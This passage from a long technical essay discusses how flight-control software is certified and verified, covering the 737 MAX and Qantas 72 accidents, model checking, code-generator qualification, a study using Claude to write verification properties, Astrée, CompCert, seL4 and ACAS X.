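In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia and Ethiopia, killing all 346 people aboard. Both had a function called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the angle of attack was high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. In each accident, that sensor read far too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it.

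In its final report on the first crash, published in 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found that Boeing had relied on incorrect assumptions about how crews would respond to a malfunction. Boeing had classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to recognise and counter the movement quickly. In recommendations published the same year, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) added that Boeing's simulator tests had not included the other cockpit warnings that a faulty sensor sets off, which the pilots in the accidents also had to deal with.

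The MCAS code did what Boeing had specified, but wrong assumptions had led to a bad requirement. The sensors gave false readings, which every designer has to expect. A "catastrophic" classification would have triggered the rule that no single failure may cause such a condition, and Boeing could not have defended a design that depended on one sensor.

However, one finding in the Indonesian report concerns software that did not meet its requirements. The cockpit displays should have warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed, but the software showed the warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator. Boeing acknowledged in 2019 that this did not meet the requirement. The investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor, partly because the warning could have led mechanics to the faulty sensor before the final flight. It was one factor among many, and probably a small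 one, but even the narrow claim that no airliner has crashed because certified software failed to meet its requirements now needs a qualification.

### What failed on Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 on Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet when it twice pitched down without a command. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) counted at least 119 injured among the 315 people aboard, 12 of them seriously.

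The ATSB's final report, published in 2011, describes two problems. First, one of the three units that supply air data to the flight-control computers began to send brief false values, or spikes. The investigators suspected a hardware weakness but never identified the trigger. Second, the computers mishandled the spikes. When one angle-of-attack reading jumped, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to live data. If another spike arrived at that point, they used it as a real measurement. The aeroplane then appeared to be close to a stall, so the computers pushed the nose down.

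The ATSB treated this as a limitation in the algorithm's design, so the failure was in the requirements rather than the code. It also found that Airbus's safety assessment in the early 1990s had not fully considered frequent spikes from one of these units. This failed assumption, like the one about the MAX pilots, arose outside the process that DO-178 covers.

This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340, a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. A single event supports only a loose estimate, but that rate would be acceptable for a hazardous failure condition and about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. Ten test rigs running for a year on perfectly realistic inputs would have had about a 0.3% chance of finding the fault.

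### What failed in the A320 recall

The cause of the JetBlue incident in October 2025 is less clear. Early accounts reported 15 injuries, but US investigators later counted 22, according to FlightGlobal's *JetBlue A320 lost 100ft altitude in upset that preceded software grounding*. A notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, puts the pitch-down at four to five seconds. The pitch-down probably occurred while control was switching between two of the elevator and aileron computers (ELACs).

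The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace version L104 of the ELAC with an earlier version, L103+, before the next passenger flight. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July 2026, states that in the worst case, an elevator movement could overload the aircraft's structure. It calls the ELAC malfunction only a "possible contributing factor" in the incident, but EASA's announcement of the directive attributes the susceptibility to a software update.

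In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Dewi Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains how airlines could fix a radiation problem by going back to older software. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer's memory, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Daniels writes that the main protection is redundancy, in which three channels do the same calculation and the other two outvote a corrupted one. Software can add further protection. On the Airbus A380's landing-gear system, he and his colleagues kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit inverted. If a particle corrupted one copy, the program could detect the change and restore the value from another.

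Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a new function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that the software did not protect the data well enough. The NTSB's investigation was still open when he wrote in May 2026. If Airbus is right about radiation, the event started in the hardware and the software failed to contain it. Nobody has published evidence showing whether the L104 code departed from its requirements or the requirements omitted the protection.

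L104 passed certification and caused trouble soon after its release. Daniels finds that surprising because guidance on flipped bits has existed for years. A document published with DO-178C lists more than 20 countermeasures.

### Why does the process work?

Critics of the standard object that evidence about a process does not measure the product, since a team can follow every plan and still write a dangerous program. Rushby also asks why meeting the extra objectives at level A should make failures a hundred times rarer than at level B. The permitted failure rate falls from 10⁻⁷ at level B to 10⁻⁹ at level A, but the extra objectives only provide more evidence that the code is correct.

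He lists other possible reasons for the good record. Investigators study every accident and feed the lessons back into the rules. Airliners resemble one another and change slowly. The companies are few and experienced, and Airbus and Boeing have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely. If these factors explain most of the record, a newcomer could meet all 71 objectives and still produce much worse software. Rushby was already worried in 2011 about companies outsourcing development to places without a tradition of safety work. The invented freighter, with a new kind of operation and perhaps a new company behind it, would lack several of these advantages.

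The best defence of the standard comes from Holloway and Graydon, who went through DO-178C line by line to reconstruct its implied argument. They separate a main argument about the software from a "confidence argument" about whether to believe the evidence. At level D, the main argument is that the high-level requirements properly reflect the system requirements and that the executable program satisfies the high-level requirements. Test results from the program support the second claim with evidence about the product itself. Most of the process evidence, such as planning and quality assurance, belongs to the confidence argument. Calling the whole standard "process-based" is therefore only partly fair.

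Their reconstruction also suggests an answer to Rushby's puzzle. Every difference between levels A and B falls within the confidence argument. Level A software needs the same properties as level B software, but its developers must be surer that it has them. By Rushby's own formula, this greater confidence should mean a lower chance of a hidden fault. The reconstruction does not explain why the improvement should be a factor of 100.

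Another common objection is that correct software may still be unsafe. Holloway and Graydon agree that this is true in general, but argue that aviation can treat correct software as safe because a separate safety assessment supplies the requirements and examines any derived ones. They complain that some critics seem unaware of this. Their defence of DO-178C is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the safety assessment, and on the 737 MAX and Qantas flight 72 the mistake occurred in that assessment.

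Holloway and Graydon were less successful at finding the reasons for individual objectives. In many places, neither the standard nor its supporting documents explained why meeting certain objectives was enough. Because they had a rule against guessing, Holloway and Graydon could write only that meeting them *is* enough. The committee that wrote DO-178C had also tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed, sometimes intensely, about why, and they disagreed even more about which levels each should apply to. Rushby (2016) said in a talk, "We don't really know why DO-178B worked".

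The missing reasons matter when an applicant wants to replace an objective's usual method with a new one. The new method must serve the same intent, but the standard rarely states that intent. A tool that tested code as thoroughly as MC/DC might seem an adequate replacement, but it could miss vague requirements or unreachable code without anyone noticing.

One alternative is to require every applicant to write a safety case, an argument that its particular aircraft is safe. Rushby sees advantages in this, including less wasted effort and more room for new techniques. But after a British military Nimrod crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless. A standard at least holds every project to a minimum based on decades of shared experience.

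Better data would help settle the dispute. Developers do not publish their internal records, so outsiders usually learn about a fault only after it has caused an incident. They cannot compare projects that met a given objective with those that did not, or find out which of the 71 objectives catch dangerous mistakes.

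## Developing from models and generating the code

Engineers can run a model, unlike a requirement written in English, so they can find some mistakes that would otherwise often stay hidden until a programmer had written the code. Generating the code from the model also removes many chances for a programmer to misread a requirement, but any mistakes left in the model will carry over into the aeroplane's software.

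### What a model may replace

In DO-331, a specification model replaces high-level requirements and a design model replaces low-level requirements, as the testing company LDRA explains. For the freighter, a specification model might show only when the aeroplane should climb or descend. The design model would add the memory, the timing and the order of calculation, in enough detail for a tool to generate code. One model cannot count as both, so there is always a requirement above the design model to check it against.

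Simulation can count as evidence for some of these checks. MathWorks' *Qualified Model Verification* says that under DO-331, simulation can show that low-level requirements comply with the high-level ones, that they are accurate, consistent and verifiable, and that the algorithms are accurate. But simulation does not replace tests of the finished program on the flight computer, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. A simulation usually runs on a desktop computer, with a different processor and often a different compiler. Developers who measure how much of the model their simulations exercised must still make the same measurement on the generated code.

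The boundary has not always been clear. EASA's proposed memorandum *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013) listed several subjects that DO-178C and its supplements did not cover in enough detail, including the use of simulation for certification credit.

### Simulink and Lustre

Engineers build models in two MathWorks tools, connecting blocks on a diagram in Simulink and drawing state machines in its companion, Stateflow. More than 60% of engineers use Simulink to develop and simulate systems that combine software with physical machinery, according to *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges* (Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues, 2020). *Best practices for developing DO-178 compliant software using Model-Based Design* (Estrada, Dillaber and Sasaki, 2013), by three MathWorks engineers, described generating code from such models as already common on DO-178B projects.

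The main alternative is Lustre, a language of equations that dates from 1987. Ansys sells SCADE Suite, a graphical tool that grew out of it. Time in Lustre advances in steps, and every variable has one value at each step. Its two time operators are "pre x", which means the value of x one step ago, and "a -> b", which means a at the first step and b at every later one.

The difference between the two languages shows in an equation such as

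a = 1 − a

In Simulink, this is an algebraic loop, because a depends on itself within a single step. Simulink tries to solve the equation numerically, which here gives 0.5. Lustre forbids the equation, so the engineer must specify which earlier value they mean. Writing "a = 0 -> 1 − pre a" gives the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, instead of a constant 0.5. Mavridou and colleagues regard algebraic loops as poor practice because the simulator then determines what the model does.

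Simulink also lets engineers mix blocks that change continuously with blocks that change in steps. This is useful for modelling an airframe, but a flight computer works in steps. The analysis that Mavridou and colleagues ran also worked in steps, so they first had to replace the continuous blocks with stepwise versions.

A project can ban loops and continuous blocks from its design models. *DO 178C ED 12C Model Based Supplement* (2010), a set of slides by the consultancy APSYS, includes among the planning documents a modelling standard that covers the language's syntax and meaning and sets limits on complexity. A careful Simulink team can therefore get much of Lustre's clarity, but it has to write and enforce rules that are built into Lustre.

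An exact language still needs correct tools. One of the models that Mavridou and colleagues translated into Lustre contained an algebraic loop. Kind2 should have rejected the model but failed to detect the loop. Kind2's developers confirmed that this was a bug and fixed it.

### Climbing and descending at once

The freighter's mode logic decides when to climb or descend towards a height that the supervisor has chosen. It must never command both together. It has three inputs, each true or false at every step:

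- **low**: the aeroplane is more than 50 metres below the chosen height
- **high**: it is more than 50 metres above
- **level**: it is within 10 metres

A climb should start when the aeroplane is low and continue until it is level, so the logic has to remember what it was doing. In Lustre, a first attempt might be:

climb = low -> (low or (pre climb and not level))

descend = high -> (high or (pre descend and not level))

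At the first step, the aeroplane climbs if it is low. At every later step, it climbs if it is low, or if it was already climbing and is not yet level. The second equation does the same for descending. The property to check is that "climb and descend" is false at every step.

A model checker looks for any sequence of inputs that breaks the property. It might first return a case in which low and high are both true at the start. The aeroplane cannot be both below and above the same height, so the engineers add the assumption that low and high are never true together. On the next run, the checker finds a different counterexample:

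| Step | low | high | level | climb | descend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | false | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false | **true** | **true** |

A climb and a descent can both be active at once. Suppose the aeroplane is at 1,500 metres and climbing towards 2,000 when the supervisor changes the chosen height to 1,000. The aeroplane is now too high, so a descent begins, but the climb also continues because the aeroplane has never been level. A test team could easily miss this if every test kept the same chosen height throughout.

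The repair is to end a climb when the aeroplane is high and end a descent when it is low:

climb = low -> (low or (pre climb and not level and not high))

descend = high -> (high or (pre descend and not level and not low))

The checker can now prove by induction that the property holds for flights of any length. At the first step, climb equals low and descend equals high, and low and high are never both true. For any later step, suppose that at most one command was on at the step before. If the aeroplane is low, the new condition ends any descent, and if it is high, the new condition ends any climb. If it is neither, a command can only continue from the previous step, so at most one is still on.

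It also depends on the added assumption. If a later designer takes "low" from an air-pressure altimeter and "high" from satellite positioning, "low" and "high" can both be true when the instruments disagree badly. The repaired logic will then command a climb and a descent together. Adding "and not climb" to the whole descend equation would remove the need for the assumption, but somebody would have to decide that climbing is safer when the instruments disagree. The property is also weak by itself, since logic that never commanded anything would satisfy it. The engineers need a second property, such as that the aeroplane climbs whenever it is low.

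### NASA's tools on ten industrial problems

Lockheed Martin Aeronautics published ten problems to test formal tools. Each problem has a Simulink model and requirements in plain English. The set includes an autopilot, a monitor for three redundant signals and a small neural network. Mavridou and colleagues, most of them at NASA's Ames Research Center, tried two of the centre's own tools on all ten problems.

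Engineers use the first tool, FRET, to write requirements in restricted English, with fields for the component, the response and, if needed, the mode, condition and timing. FRET translates each requirement into logic and explains its exact meaning with text and diagrams. The second tool, CoCoSim, translates the Simulink model and the requirements into Lustre and passes them to a checker such as Kind2.

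The researchers expressed 69 of the 74 requirements in FRET and analysed 64 with Kind2. Kind2 proved 23, found counterexamples to 23, and reached no answer on 18. The failures included all four requirements for the neural network, which had only two inputs and two hidden layers.

The 23 counterexamples do not mean 23 faults in the models. Some requirements contradicted each other. One told the autopilot to go from its transition state to standby when the pilot takes control. Another told it to go from the same state to normal operation when the sensor data are good. Kind2 found the case in which both conditions hold, and the researchers repaired the second requirement by adding that the pilot is not in control. Other counterexamples came from simplifications. Kind2 cannot reason about cosines, so the researchers told it only that a cosine lies between −1 and 1, and it returned a counterexample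 in which the cosine of 0 was 0. (The correct value is 1.)

At least one counterexample did suggest that the model was faulty. If the aeroplane is banked at more than 30° when the autopilot's roll-hold mode starts, the autopilot should hold a bank of 30° in the same direction. In the counterexample, the bank went from 0° to −90° in one step as the mode started, and the autopilot held 0° instead of −30° because the model was using the angle from the step before. The researchers then changed the requirement to use the previous angle, and Kind2 proved it. They blame the model for the original failure, but under the new requirement the autopilot no longer has to hold a bank of 30°. If engineers keep rewriting a requirement until it agrees with the model, they will eventually get a proof, but it may only confirm what the model already does.

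Model size was the other obstacle. Kind2 produced a result for every query about an individual part of the autopilot, usually in under a second, but for none about the autopilot and aircraft together, because the complete model contained the algebraic loop.

### Trusting the code generator

Once the model is right, a generator turns it into C or another programming language. The generator may make mistakes. Developers can review its output as if a person had written it, but that takes much of the work that generating the code was meant to avoid. The usual alternative is to qualify the generator under DO-330, so that nobody has to check its output against the model. SCADE's generator, KCG, is the best-known example. Ansys describes its C and Ada generators as qualified for aviation and under standards for railways, cars and industrial systems.

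For level A software, a generator whose output nobody reviews needs the highest of DO-330's five qualification levels. Its makers must plan, trace and test it roughly as carefully as flight software. *Methodology Handbook / SCADE Suite with DO-178C Objectives*, published by Ansys, goes through the standard's objectives to show where a qualified generator saves work, though Ansys has a commercial interest in showing this. The evidence for the generator is again mostly about its development process, so it has the same strengths and weaknesses as other software that meets a standard. The aircraft will usually also contain handwritten code, which the qualification does not cover.

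Another option is to prove something about each program after generating it. In *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, Scott, Perez and colleagues (2025) did this for Copilot. NASA uses this language to write monitors, which are small programs that watch a vehicle in flight and raise an alarm. Copilot programs are equations over time steps, much like Lustre's, and a compiler turns them into C. FRET can also produce Copilot monitors from its requirements, according to *Adventures in FRET and Specification* (2025).

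Their tool, CopilotVerifier, proves that the C program and the Copilot program raise the same alarms, with the same values, at every step for every input. By default, it also requires proof that the C program performs no undefined operation, such as reading outside an array. The method, called bisimulation, works like the induction for the mode logic. The tool shows that the two programs start in matching states, and that if they match before a step, they match after it.

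One example is a thermostat that averages the last five temperatures and turns the heating on below 18°C and off above 21°C. The C program keeps the five temperatures in an array and overwrites the oldest with each new one. CopilotVerifier had to prove five facts about the starting state and 44 about a single step. Thirty of the 44 were checks that the program never reads or writes outside an array.

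The work exposed several faults in the compiler. In one, a function that gives the sign of a number returned 0 for an input of zero in the Copilot program but 1 in the generated C. Others involved unsafe use of memory, and Scott and colleagues doubt that random testing would have found them. They finished the project in just under a year. NASA's Langley Research Center has flown verified monitors on drones, where they warned of dangerous mode changes such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. CopilotVerifier also checked a monitor that detects when an uncrewed aircraft is too close to another, and the proof took less than a second.

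CopilotVerifier is that fast partly because, by default, it does not calculate the results of arithmetic on decimal numbers. It proves only that both programs perform the same operations in the same order, so it would not detect that the monitor's formula lost accuracy or divided by zero. It also relies on Clang, a widely used C compiler, and analyses the code at Clang's lowest optimisation setting. Users who choose a higher setting for the flight version must trust Clang to preserve the program's meaning. A monitor that checks the wrong condition will also pass, because the proof only compares the monitor with the C code generated from it.

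A more ambitious option is to prove once that the compiler is correct for every program it accepts. Researchers have done this for Lustre with a compiler called Vélus, whose proof extends down to assembly code. That was more work than Scott and colleagues could take on for Copilot. For most projects, checking each program looks like a better use of effort. DO-330 also has less strict requirements for a checking tool than for a generator, because a faulty checker can only miss an error, while a faulty generator can put one into the aircraft. However, Scott and colleagues are still working on making their proofs acceptable to auditors, whereas qualified generators have an established route to approval.

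### Asking a language model to write the properties

With FRET, an engineer still has to rewrite each requirement and connect its terms to the right signals in the model. Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this with a system called SpecVerify, described in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, an English requirement and the C code it applied to. Claude rewrote the requirement more precisely and turned it into assertions, which are statements in the code that must be true whenever the program reaches them. A checker called ESBMC then looked for inputs that would make an assertion false.

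The SpecVerify evaluation used nine of the ten Lockheed Martin problems, with 58 requirements in total, and generated the C code from the Simulink models. The tenth problem, the complete autopilot, could not be converted. SpecVerify settled 27 of the 58 requirements, either by proving them or by finding a counterexample. This is its reported "verification accuracy" of 46.5%, which is not the share of requirements that held. CoCoSim also settled 27. A version that used ChatGPT settled 15, and 23 of its assertions had errors.

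The 46.5% success rate probably overstates every tool's performance. Thirteen of the 27 successes came from one problem, the autopilot state machine, whose requirements were training cases for every tool, according to a footnote. Without those requirements, SpecVerify and CoCoSim each settled 14 of 45, or 31%. The right answer was also unknown for 29 of the 58 requirements, or half, although the paper gives the share as 39%.

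Claude was better at writing properties than that figure suggests, since its assertions were logically equivalent to the human ones for 46 of the 58 requirements (79%). Most of the unsettled cases failed because ESBMC ran out of time, so a newer language model alone would not solve them. Claude also avoided a mistake someone made in one of CoCoSim's checks, where a constant 0 was connected although the logic needed to add 1. As a result, the check ignored inputs above 50.

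Claude's own errors are harder to catch. For the signal monitor, the English document described the voting between three signals incorrectly, and the system could not detect the error. For an airspeed monitor, the NASA team had added the assumption that the aircraft weighs more than zero. The document never states this assumption, and Claude did not add it. Wang and colleagues point out that their own automatic process skips the stage at which a person could read Claude's version of the requirement, and that engineers normally resolve such problems by talking to each other.

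### When the model is wrong

Even if the generator works perfectly and every proof is valid, the aeroplane can misbehave because its model of the physical world is inaccurate. Suppose that at every step the pitch-control law tries to correct the whole of the current pitch error. In the model, the elevator acts immediately, so an error of 1° disappears after one step. On the real aeroplane, the elevator takes effect one step late, so each correction is for the previous error:

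*e*(*t* + 1) = *e*(*t*) − *e*(*t* − 1)

If the error starts at 1° with none before it, it goes 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 and then repeats. A proof that the nose settles after one step would be correct for the model, and the generated code would match the model exactly, but the nose would never stop swinging. No competent engineer would tune a control law so aggressively, but smaller errors in the model reduce the safety margin in the same way. Engineers have to compare the model with measurements from real flights to find these modelling errors.

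Computer arithmetic can cause a similar mismatch. The signal monitor in the Lockheed Martin problems picks the middle of three readings by choosing the one nearest their average. This always works in exact arithmetic, and CoCoSim, which uses exact fractions, found nothing wrong. But flight computers usually store decimal numbers with a fixed number of digits. Wang and colleagues report a counterexample with readings of about 1.8 × 10²⁴, 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 2. The first reading is so large that the other two appear equally far from the average, and the program picks the wrong one. A broken sensor might report such a large number, though a working one would not, and the monitor is meant to cope with broken sensors. Wang and colleagues confirmed the fault by running the program, and a version that compares the readings directly avoids it.

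Engineers can also hide a mistake by using one model for both the code and the tests. Suppose they had generated code from the freighter's unrepaired mode logic, then used a tool to generate tests from the same model. In one test, the supervisor might lower the chosen height during a climb. The tool would take the expected result from the model, which is that climb and descend are both true. The code would produce the same result and pass.

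This is why the APSYS slides derive simulation cases from the requirements above the model. The model checker found the mistake in the mode logic only because somebody had written "never both" separately from the equations. SpecVerify weakens that separation because Claude sees the code while writing the property the code must satisfy. If the English requirement is vague, Claude may write a property that describes what the code already does.

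## Proving properties of the software

The model checker that found the fault in the freighter's mode logic examined equations in a design. Engineers can also prove properties of the program itself. RTCA's DO-333, *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A* (2011), sets out the conditions for using such a proof as evidence.

### What a proof may replace

Developers who use DO-333 must write whatever they analyse in a notation with an exact mathematical meaning. They must also justify the claim that their method is sound, and state and justify every assumption, such as the range of values a sensor can send. Brown and colleagues explain that a proof that meets these conditions can replace reviewers' checks that requirements are consistent, or that low-level requirements satisfy the high-level ones. It can also replace some tests of the code. Proof is especially useful for requirements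 that contain "always" or "never".

People still have to judge whether each derived requirement should exist, because a proof cannot show this. If engineers translate an English requirement into logic, somebody also has to check that the logical version is at least as strict as the English one. Tests on the flight computer remain compulsory too. *Formal Verification of Avionics Software Products*, by Souyris, Wiels and colleagues, gives a practical reason from Airbus: a new aircraft often has new computers, so software tests also find faults in the hardware.

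Structural coverage needs a substitute, since a proof doesn't run any code. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe four activities that replace it:

- Prove each requirement in full, and verify every assumption the proof uses.
- Show that the requirements give an output for every input condition, and input conditions for every output.
- Show that no output depends on an input that the design does not mention.
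- Look for code that no requirement explains, by review or some other analysis that is not formal.

The second activity would catch a specification that covers airspeeds above and below 60 knots but not 60 itself. It would not catch the stall requirement that relies on the left sensor alone, because that requirement defines an output for every combination of inputs.

Three techniques do most of the work on code, and they establish different things.

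| Technique | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | No run divides by zero, overflows or reads outside an array | That the program calculates the right answer |
| Deductive proof | A piece of code meets its written contract | That the contract is right |
| Verified compilation | The machine code behaves as the source code does | That the source code is right, or that the processor works |

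### Abstract interpretation on Airbus flight controls

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program using sets of possible values instead of single values. The simplest sets are ranges. If an airspeed is between 50 and 200 and the program doubles it, the result is between 100 and 400, so one calculation covers every airspeed in that range.

A tool that tracks only the range of each variable produces false alarms. For example, a program might record in B whether X is zero, and later divide by X only if B is false. The division is safe, but the tool doesn't track how B and X are related, so it will warn about a division by zero. Astrée, a C program analyser developed at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris, tracks that relationship and raises no alarm.

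Engineers have to investigate every false alarm. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* points out that even one per 100 operations means 1,000 in a program with 100,000 operations. Astrée's developers therefore specialised it for control programs, which repeat a fixed cycle of reading inputs, calculating and writing outputs. In November 2003, Astrée proved that the Airbus A340's primary flight-control software had no run-time errors. Analysing the program's 132,000 lines took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC. Cousot (2007), one of Astrée's creators, put the equivalent A380 software at a million lines. The IEEE Control Systems Society (IEEE CSS, 2019) reports that Astrée analysed A380 fly-by-wire code in 14 hours without a false alarm.

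Getting to zero alarms takes work. Delmas and Souyris, in *Astrée*, describe an Airbus control program of about 200,000 lines that produced 467 alarms on the first run. Many came from one small routine that made the calculated ranges grow far too wide. The Astrée team had to add a new option to the tool, which reduced the total to 327. The Airbus engineers then traced many of the remaining alarms to a widely used interpolation function. They inserted hints that made Astrée consider the function's cases separately, which left 11 alarms.

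At least one of the 11 was real. The program checked that two hardware readings were each at least 25 and divided by their sum. But it read the hardware again for the division, and by then both readings could have been zero. To expose this, a tester would have had to change both readings to zero in the instant between the check and the division.

An alarm that nobody investigates may also hide others. In an example from Delmas and Souyris, a program writes to a four-element array with an index that may be as high as 10, and then divides by *x*. A write outside the array could set *x* to zero. Astrée warns about the write but not about the division, because it assumes the run ended at the first error. Astrée's results are a proof only if engineers clear every alarm.

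The proof also depends on what the engineers told the tool. For the 200,000-line program, they supplied the range of every hardware input, rewrote some assembly functions in C and removed others. They also set a maximum of 3.6 million cycles, which would cover ten hours of operation if the program ran 100 cycles a second. Such a limit can matter. In 2015, the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the power on Boeing 787s periodically because a counter in the generator controllers would overflow after 248 days.

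### Proof in place of unit tests

A program can be free of run-time errors and still move the elevator the wrong way. To prove that a function does what it should, engineers write a contract for it, made up of a precondition that must be true when the function starts and a postcondition that must be true when it finishes. The tool then works backwards from the postcondition.

The freighter's elevator command must satisfy δ_min ≤ δ ≤ δ_max. Suppose the programmer writes only one line:

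if δ > δ_max, set δ to δ_max

If δ was above δ_max, the line sets it to δ_max, and the postcondition holds as long as δ_min ≤ δ_max. Otherwise the line does nothing, and the postcondition holds only if δ was already at least δ_min. Nothing guarantees this, so the proof fails, and the unproved condition shows that the check of the lower limit is missing. Once the programmer adds that check, it remains only to prove that δ_min ≤ δ_max, where both limits are constants.

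The repaired proof assumes that δ is an ordinary number. Computers that use decimal arithmetic also have a special value called "not a number", which can result from dividing zero by zero. Every "greater than" or "less than" comparison with it counts as false, so it would pass both checks and reach the elevator. Engineers therefore need a separate proof that no earlier calculation produces this value. *Formalise to automate*, by Brahmi, Delmas and colleagues, reports that Airbus combines its tools for this sort of reason. The company's deductive prover assumes that arithmetic never overflows, and other analysers check that assumption. A tool called Fluctuat shows that rounding errors are small enough for the prover to treat decimal numbers as exact.

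Since 2002, Airbus has used deductive proof in place of some unit tests, which test one function at a time. Moy and Ledinot report its use on parts of critical software for the A400M, A380 and A350. Engineers write each function's low-level requirements as a contract, and the prover checks the C code against the contract. Even with the extra analysis of the compiled code, this takes less work overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers can repeat the proofs with little effort after a change.

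Dassault's engineers tried proof on the flight-control software of Falcon business jets, in units of about 50,000 lines. They had a few hundred properties to check, mostly that a value stays within a range even when inputs are abnormal. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of these, and deductive proof the rest. The setup took about one person-month, roughly as long as the manual analysis it replaced. The manual analysis had to be repeated for every release, so from the second release on, proof saved about a person-month each time.

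By 2018, Airbus was deploying a process in which engineers wrote all low-level requirements in a formal language. Brahmi and colleagues report that unit proof could verify about 90% of the implementation, and that about 90% of the proofs were automatic once an engineer had supplied the loop invariants. A loop invariant is a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop, and finding one often takes ingenuity. Airbus wanted to cut the cost of design and unit verification by 75%. Brahmi and colleagues had no definite measurements but were confident of a 50% reduction, and they acknowledged that the project had not reached its target.

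Unit proof checks each function separately, so it can miss a mistake in which one function was written with a wrong assumption about what another does. In 2009, Souyris and colleagues knew of no affordable way to prove that a whole avionics program met its requirements, and Airbus still used tests to check this.

### CompCert and the compiler tests

A property proved about source code holds for the software on the aircraft only if the compiler preserves it. Yang, Chen and colleagues showed in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011) that compilers do not always do so. They wrote Csmith, which generates random but valid C programs, and used it to test compilers. In three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently generated wrong code for others.

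One of those compilers was CompCert, which the French computer scientist Xavier Leroy developed together with a machine-checked proof. The proof shows that the code CompCert produces behaves as the source program does, provided that the source program's behaviour is defined. In a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), Yang and colleagues call it "striking" that CompCert had none of the bugs they had found in the middle end of every other compiler, the part that rearranges a program to make it faster. They used about six years of processor time to look for cases where the 2011 development version produced wrong code, and found none.

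They did find faults in earlier versions, in places that the proof did not cover. Some were in the unverified front end, which reads the C program. In another, CompCert generated an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field. The proof held for the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, but the model left out that limit because its developers expected the next tool in the chain to reject such numbers.

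This is some of the best evidence that proof improves real software, because the same testers used the same tool on both proved and unproved compilers. By 2018, Airbus was moving CompCert into operational projects for level A software.

Analysers and provers are programs too, so they can have bugs even when the methods they implement are sound. *Explaining why Csmith matters even more than previously anticipated* (2011), from the developers of the C analysis toolkit Frama-C, reports that Csmith can also find bugs in static analysers. An analyser with such a bug could declare a dangerous program safe. Tool qualification is meant to reduce that risk, but few developers had attempted it for formal tools, according to NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*. NASA therefore paid for simulated qualifications of two formal tools between 2014 and 2016. Airbus had by then qualified several of its own.

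### The seL4 kernel and a helicopter under attack

A kernel is the central part of an operating system. It controls memory and which programs may communicate. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proves that the seL4 kernel's C code behaves only in ways its specification allows.

The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Its proof had about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of C. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years. The proof took about 20, including the tools and libraries the team had to build first, and about 11 of those person-years were specific to seL4. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar kernel in about six person-years. Testing and ordinary use had found 16 bugs, and the proof exposed well over a hundred more in the C code.

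The original proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code and hardware all worked. Researchers later proved that the machine code matches the C code for one type of processor, so the proof no longer relies on the compiler there. The specification does not cover how long operations take, so the proof does not rule out someone learning secrets by timing those operations.

The American defence research agency DARPA used seL4 in a programme called HACMS, which ran from 2012 to 2017. One of its vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. DARPA hired professional attackers, who had little trouble getting into the original system. Engineers then rebuilt parts of the software and used seL4 to confine the camera software to its own compartment of the mission computer. The attackers received full control of that compartment. They could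 crash the camera software, but they could not get out or disturb the flight controls.

The engineers relied on a proof about one small component, not the whole helicopter. That component kept the unproved parts away from the critical ones. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a proof, since better attackers might have succeeded. The freighter could use the same arrangement to keep a fault in the runway network from overwriting the pitch-control law's memory, but this would not stop the network from sending a wrong runway position through the permitted channel.

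### Which collision-avoidance advice is safe

The kernel's specification concerns only the computer. Collision avoidance also involves moving aircraft, so a proof needs a model of how they move. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) built one in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. Their subject was ACAS X, which the FAA was developing to replace the system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X takes its advice from an enormous table, which its developers calculated in advance by optimisation. (A later version for uncrewed aircraft has a form in which neural networks replace the table.)

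Nobody wrote the table's entries as rules, so there was no reasoning to check line by line. Jeannin and colleagues instead used a model of the two aircraft to prove in which situations each piece of advice would be safe, and compared the results with the table.

In the model, the two aircraft approach each other at a constant horizontal speed *c*. One pilot receives advice, and the other aircraft flies straight. The aircraft come dangerously close if they are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. A pilot advised to climb at speed *v* accelerates upwards at *a* or more, where *a* is a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, until the aircraft is climbing at *v*, and then keeps climbing at *v* or faster.

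The slowest response that still counts as obeying determines the safe region. From level flight, it gains this much height after *t* seconds:

*z*(*t*) = ½*at*² while *t* ≤ *v*/*a*

*z*(*t*) = *vt* − *v*²/(2*a*) afterwards

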